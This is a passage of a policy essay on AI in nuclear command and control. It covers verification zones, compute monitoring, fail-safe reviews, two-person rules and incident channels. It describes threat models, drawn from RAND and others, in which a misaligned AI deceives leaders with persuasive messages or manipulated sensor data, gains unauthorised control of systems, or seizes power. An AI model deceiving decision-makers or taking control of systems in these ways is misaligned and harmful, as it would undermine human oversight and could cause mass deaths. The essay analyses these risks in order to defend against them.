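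Few people have proposed practical ways to verify limits on AI, according to CSET's *AI Verification*. CSET suggests "verification zones", in which inspectors examine only the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as those that govern the use of force. For nuclear launch, that might mean the last link before the order goes out. If a person had to close a physical switch there, inspectors could examine the wiring without having to understand all the software behind it. This is probably the most promising idea, but it would mean opening one of the most secret parts of a nuclear arsenal. It would also prove little about places that inspectors did not visit, and Russia has several reserve command posts, some of them in aircraft.

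Help Net Security describes a proposal to monitor the computing power each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors now monitor nuclear material. This could reveal the development of large models, but a launch system with fixed rules needs hardly any computing power. Soviet engineers built most of one with the electronics of the 1970s and 1980s.

To judge whether humans can stop a launch, intelligence agencies would have to piece together evidence from tests, exercises, purchases and informants. Neither the 1984 test of Perimeter nor the procurement documents Danwatch reported on showed outsiders whether its crew could do so. Evidence that humans take part in a launch is easier to gather than evidence that the launch requires them. An exercise in which officers refused an order and the system stopped would be informative, but only if it used the real equipment and both sides trusted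 the demonstration.

Negotiating software inspections would also be difficult because the United States and Russia no longer have an agreement on counting missiles. New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

Still, an unverifiable promise not to automate may be easier to keep than one not to build warheads. A warhead kept secret is still useful in a war, but a dead hand deters rivals only if they know about it. A government that automated to frighten its rivals would therefore have to tell them, publicly breaking its promise, although it may also value a secret system as insurance.

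### A hostile AI without launch authority

An AI system could influence a nuclear decision without being able to launch weapons. A person or government might direct it to do harm, or it might be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

In a May 2025 report on whether AI could cause human extinction, RAND considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear use, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. A government could put AI into the decision chain, AI could deceive the decision-makers, or AI could gain unauthorised control. The deception could be "soft", using messages to persuade leaders that a strike is necessary, for instance by misrepresenting an adversary, or "hard", using manipulated technical data or signals.

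Michael Vermeer led a study that found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, and he explains why in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The world's nine nuclear-armed states have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or to irradiate all farmland. Even if an AI chose the targets that would burn most heavily, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. To cause extinction by any means, an AI would need to have that objective, control key physical systems, be able to persuade people and hide its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed.

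This finding is about extinction and does little to rule out an AI-induced nuclear war. A war could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction. Causing such a war would also require much less of an AI, which would not have to survive it or intend anyone's death. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival, makes a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It says RAND's full report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and calls them non-existential only because people would probably survive a nuclear winter.

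The group also argues that an AI could gain power without killing everyone, as Germany did when the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. That comparison leaves out the German army already in the country. But the group is right on the narrower point that extinction is the wrong threshold for judging nuclear risk.

Deception may be plausible in practice because the officers who would advise a president already depend on AI for some of their information. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball published by the Arms Control Association, quotes the head of Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. This use of AI covers much more than nuclear warning, and it does not mean that AI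 recommends strikes.

Corrupting the warning would be difficult because a false attack would have to appear in both satellite and radar data, and officers could still check the separate feeds they used to catch the errors of 1979 and 1980. But those checks work best against accidents. An adversary would try to make independent sensors fail at the same time, when officers were most ready to believe an attack was under way. If a single AI system combined all the data, an attacker might need to corrupt only that system.

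Influencing people is easier, because they get information from many places outside the warning network. AI Frontiers notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them further. These incidents didn't lead to a nuclear alert, but they show that false material can reach people with nuclear authority without passing through an intelligence agency. The report about the Chinese ship passed through military channels and had much the same effect as soft deception, although nobody intended to deceive. A hostile system could deceive more consistently and choose when to do it.

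An attacker could also do damage by making officers doubt true information. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) considers attacks on data and trust both more likely and more dangerous than attacks that disable a command centre. As systems grow more complicated, operators understand less about how the software reaches its results, and a small manipulation could lead them to distrust everything it produces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has warned that cyberattacks could give commanders false warnings or make them unsure that they control their forces.

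Doubt does not necessarily lead to a launch, and in the war games it mostly made players more cautious. But the players knew which system was vulnerable, and they never faced a convincing false attack with only minutes to respond. Schneider worries more about indirect effects. Frightened governments could put forces on alert and delegate launch authority in advance, which would make a small fault more likely to cause an accident.

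### What withholding launch authority prevents

A software fault cannot start a nuclear war by itself if a person must act before any missile is launched. A hostile AI that had taken over a warning system would still have to convince someone, who could hesitate, telephone a radar site or refuse. It would also have to fool the people who control a launch. Misleading an intelligence analyst can lead to a dangerous boarding at sea, but launching American missiles requires an order from the president and crews who accept it as genuine.

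Withholding launch authority from software also removes the most attractive target for an intruder. If software could launch missiles, anyone who gained control of it could fire them or feed it data that triggered a launch. Software cannot turn a key or perform another physical step reserved for a person over a network. RAND expected an advanced AI to interact with nuclear systems through cyber rather than physical interfaces, so requiring such a step addresses the kind of unauthorised control RAND considered.

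Human control does not stop an AI from persuading the person with the key. How well it still protects against a launch depends on whether that person has time and independent information, and on how strongly automation bias affects the decision. Few other safeguards could provide as much protection for so little money, but this one fails when the deception is most convincing.

### Safeguards and their costs

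#### Agreed exclusions

Governments could agree that AI may never order a launch, or that neither side will attack the other's nuclear command system with cyber weapons. Perimeter and the plans that teams wrote in the war games suggest that a leader might delegate the launch decision, so AI Frontiers is too confident when it calls measures against AI launch symbolic on the grounds that no leader was going to do so. A clear ban has few drawbacks, and gives officials who oppose automation something to cite when a frightened leader asks for it. But it cannot do much about deception, and diplomats should not spend so long on it that they neglect AI in warning and advice.

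A ban on hacking nuclear command systems would be more useful because it would reduce one of the fears that make automation attractive, but it would also be much harder to keep. In the second scenario of the war games, more than four-fifths of the teams with a cyber weapon used it, even when they were vulnerable to the same attack. Schneider and colleagues note that a government that held back would have no real way to verify that its rival was doing the same.

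Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 meeting wanted AI companies to refuse to let their models exercise launch authority. But a military can change suppliers, and a dead hand does not need a commercial model. Participants also doubted that governments could monitor AI the way the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist who wrote a paper for the meeting, explains that only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb, so inspectors know what to measure. No particular amount of computing power marks the point at which an AI system becomes dangerous.

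#### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, independent experts periodically examine nuclear weapons and related systems to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new generation of reviews that cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave as designed, that people can test them adequately and that human judgement remains central. AI may undermine all three assumptions, both in the launch chain and in other systems, such as those used for intelligence analysis.

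A government can start such a review without negotiating with anyone, which makes it the most practical of these proposals. Reviewers could also find out whether a system has an automatic mode and who can switch it on. But suitable reviewers are hard to find, because they would need both access to some of a state's best-kept secrets and a good understanding of modern AI. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the people who build AI and the people who run nuclear forces often do not understand each other's work. A review also becomes outdated when somebody updates the software, and a secret review will not reassure a rival.

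The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing AI separately for each nuclear use, including how it performs when an adversary manipulates its data and how well officers perform when using it. Results on one task are weak evidence of performance on another, since models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. Thorough testing would slow the adoption of useful software, including software that could prevent false alarms. This delay is a real drawback, but it is tolerable where existing systems work.

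#### Written standards for human control

According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, having a human in the loop has historically meant that people check the command system's information, deal with technical problems and make the launch decision. A written standard could let auditors check that this happens by specifying which officer must compare the raw sensor data, what must happen if the sources disagree, and which human action must follow an alarm before anyone can launch.

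Standards could also stop software from gradually taking on new roles. An office might install a tool to sort satellite images, then use it to rank threats and eventually to suggest responses, without anyone deciding that AI should advise on nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists proposes "firebreaks", which would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation for each move to a more sensitive function. Panda also wants to extend the American programme that screens people who work with nuclear weapons. He cites reports that using AI has changed some people's behaviour, which is a reason to check for undue influence on officers as well as faults in the machines.

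Detailed rules take up time in an emergency, and officers may follow them mechanically, as the Pentagon's duty officer seems to have done in June 1980. A standard should therefore require certain checks before a launch but never require a launch once they are complete. Publishing the full standard would help an attacker, so governments would probably publish the principles and keep the procedures secret.

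#### Incident channels

If a government discovers that an AI system has produced false data about an attack, it needs a way to tell the other side quickly. The channel that the United States and China are setting up for AI incidents might help if officers could use it within minutes. The Federation of American Scientists mentions CATALINK, a proposed crisis communications system, as another model. Governments would also benefit from routine reports of smaller failures, because a fault in one country's warning software may exist in another's.

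However, reporting a failure reveals a weakness, which a government may fear the other side will exploit. In a crisis, the recipient would also have to decide whether to believe the message. A state that was attacking deliberately would have good reason to call and blame a computer, and AI makes it easier to imitate a voice or a face. A communication channel is therefore most useful when both sides test it regularly and the recipient has other evidence to check the message against.

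#### Longer decision time

More time would help against both deception and honest mistakes. Participants in the February meeting noted that delay can calm a crisis by leaving time for diplomacy. A commentary in AI Frontiers favors limiting hypersonic weapons over banning AI from launch decisions, on the grounds that these weapons cut decision time to less than ten minutes. But satellites should still detect a hypersonic glider's launch as early as any other missile's, so such limits would gain less time than the commentary suggests.

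Forces and command links that can survive an attack relieve pressure on leaders more reliably. Schneider recommends several redundant centres for information and command, which she considers the safest and most expensive option. The United States already expects to spend nearly $1 trillion on its nuclear forces over ten years. Better protection for a few central sites would cost less, but a successful attack on one could disable much of the network. Dispersal can also create complicated networks that serve conventional forces as well. These are harder to understand, which can make accidents more likely, and an enemy aiming at another target may hit part of the nuclear system.

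Waiting to confirm an attack is less risky for a state with submarines at sea. A state that depends on a few land-based missiles might lose them before it was sure it was under attack, and such states are also among those most tempted to automate retaliation.

According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a group of Nobel laureates has called for longer decision times and a "two-person rule", which would require at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force. The protection this rule adds would depend on how independently the two people judge. Suppose each of two leaders would accept a particular false alarm one time in ten. If they judged it independently, both would accept it one time in a hundred. If the second followed the first half the time and otherwise judged independently, both would accept it about 5.5 times in a hundred. If both relied on the same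 corrupted briefing, the rule might add almost no protection.

Requiring two leaders to agree would also make retaliation less certain. If each would independently order it after 90 per cent of real attacks, both would do so after about 81 per cent. That chance of retaliation is still far higher than most attackers would risk. A more serious objection is that an attack might kill one of the two leaders. The rule would therefore need named successors, and a government that feared losing them all might again consider automating retaliation. The war games give some reason to think a second opinion works while people are alive to give it. In one case, a player acting as head of state pushed for nuclear use, and the rest of the cabinet refused and impeached that player.
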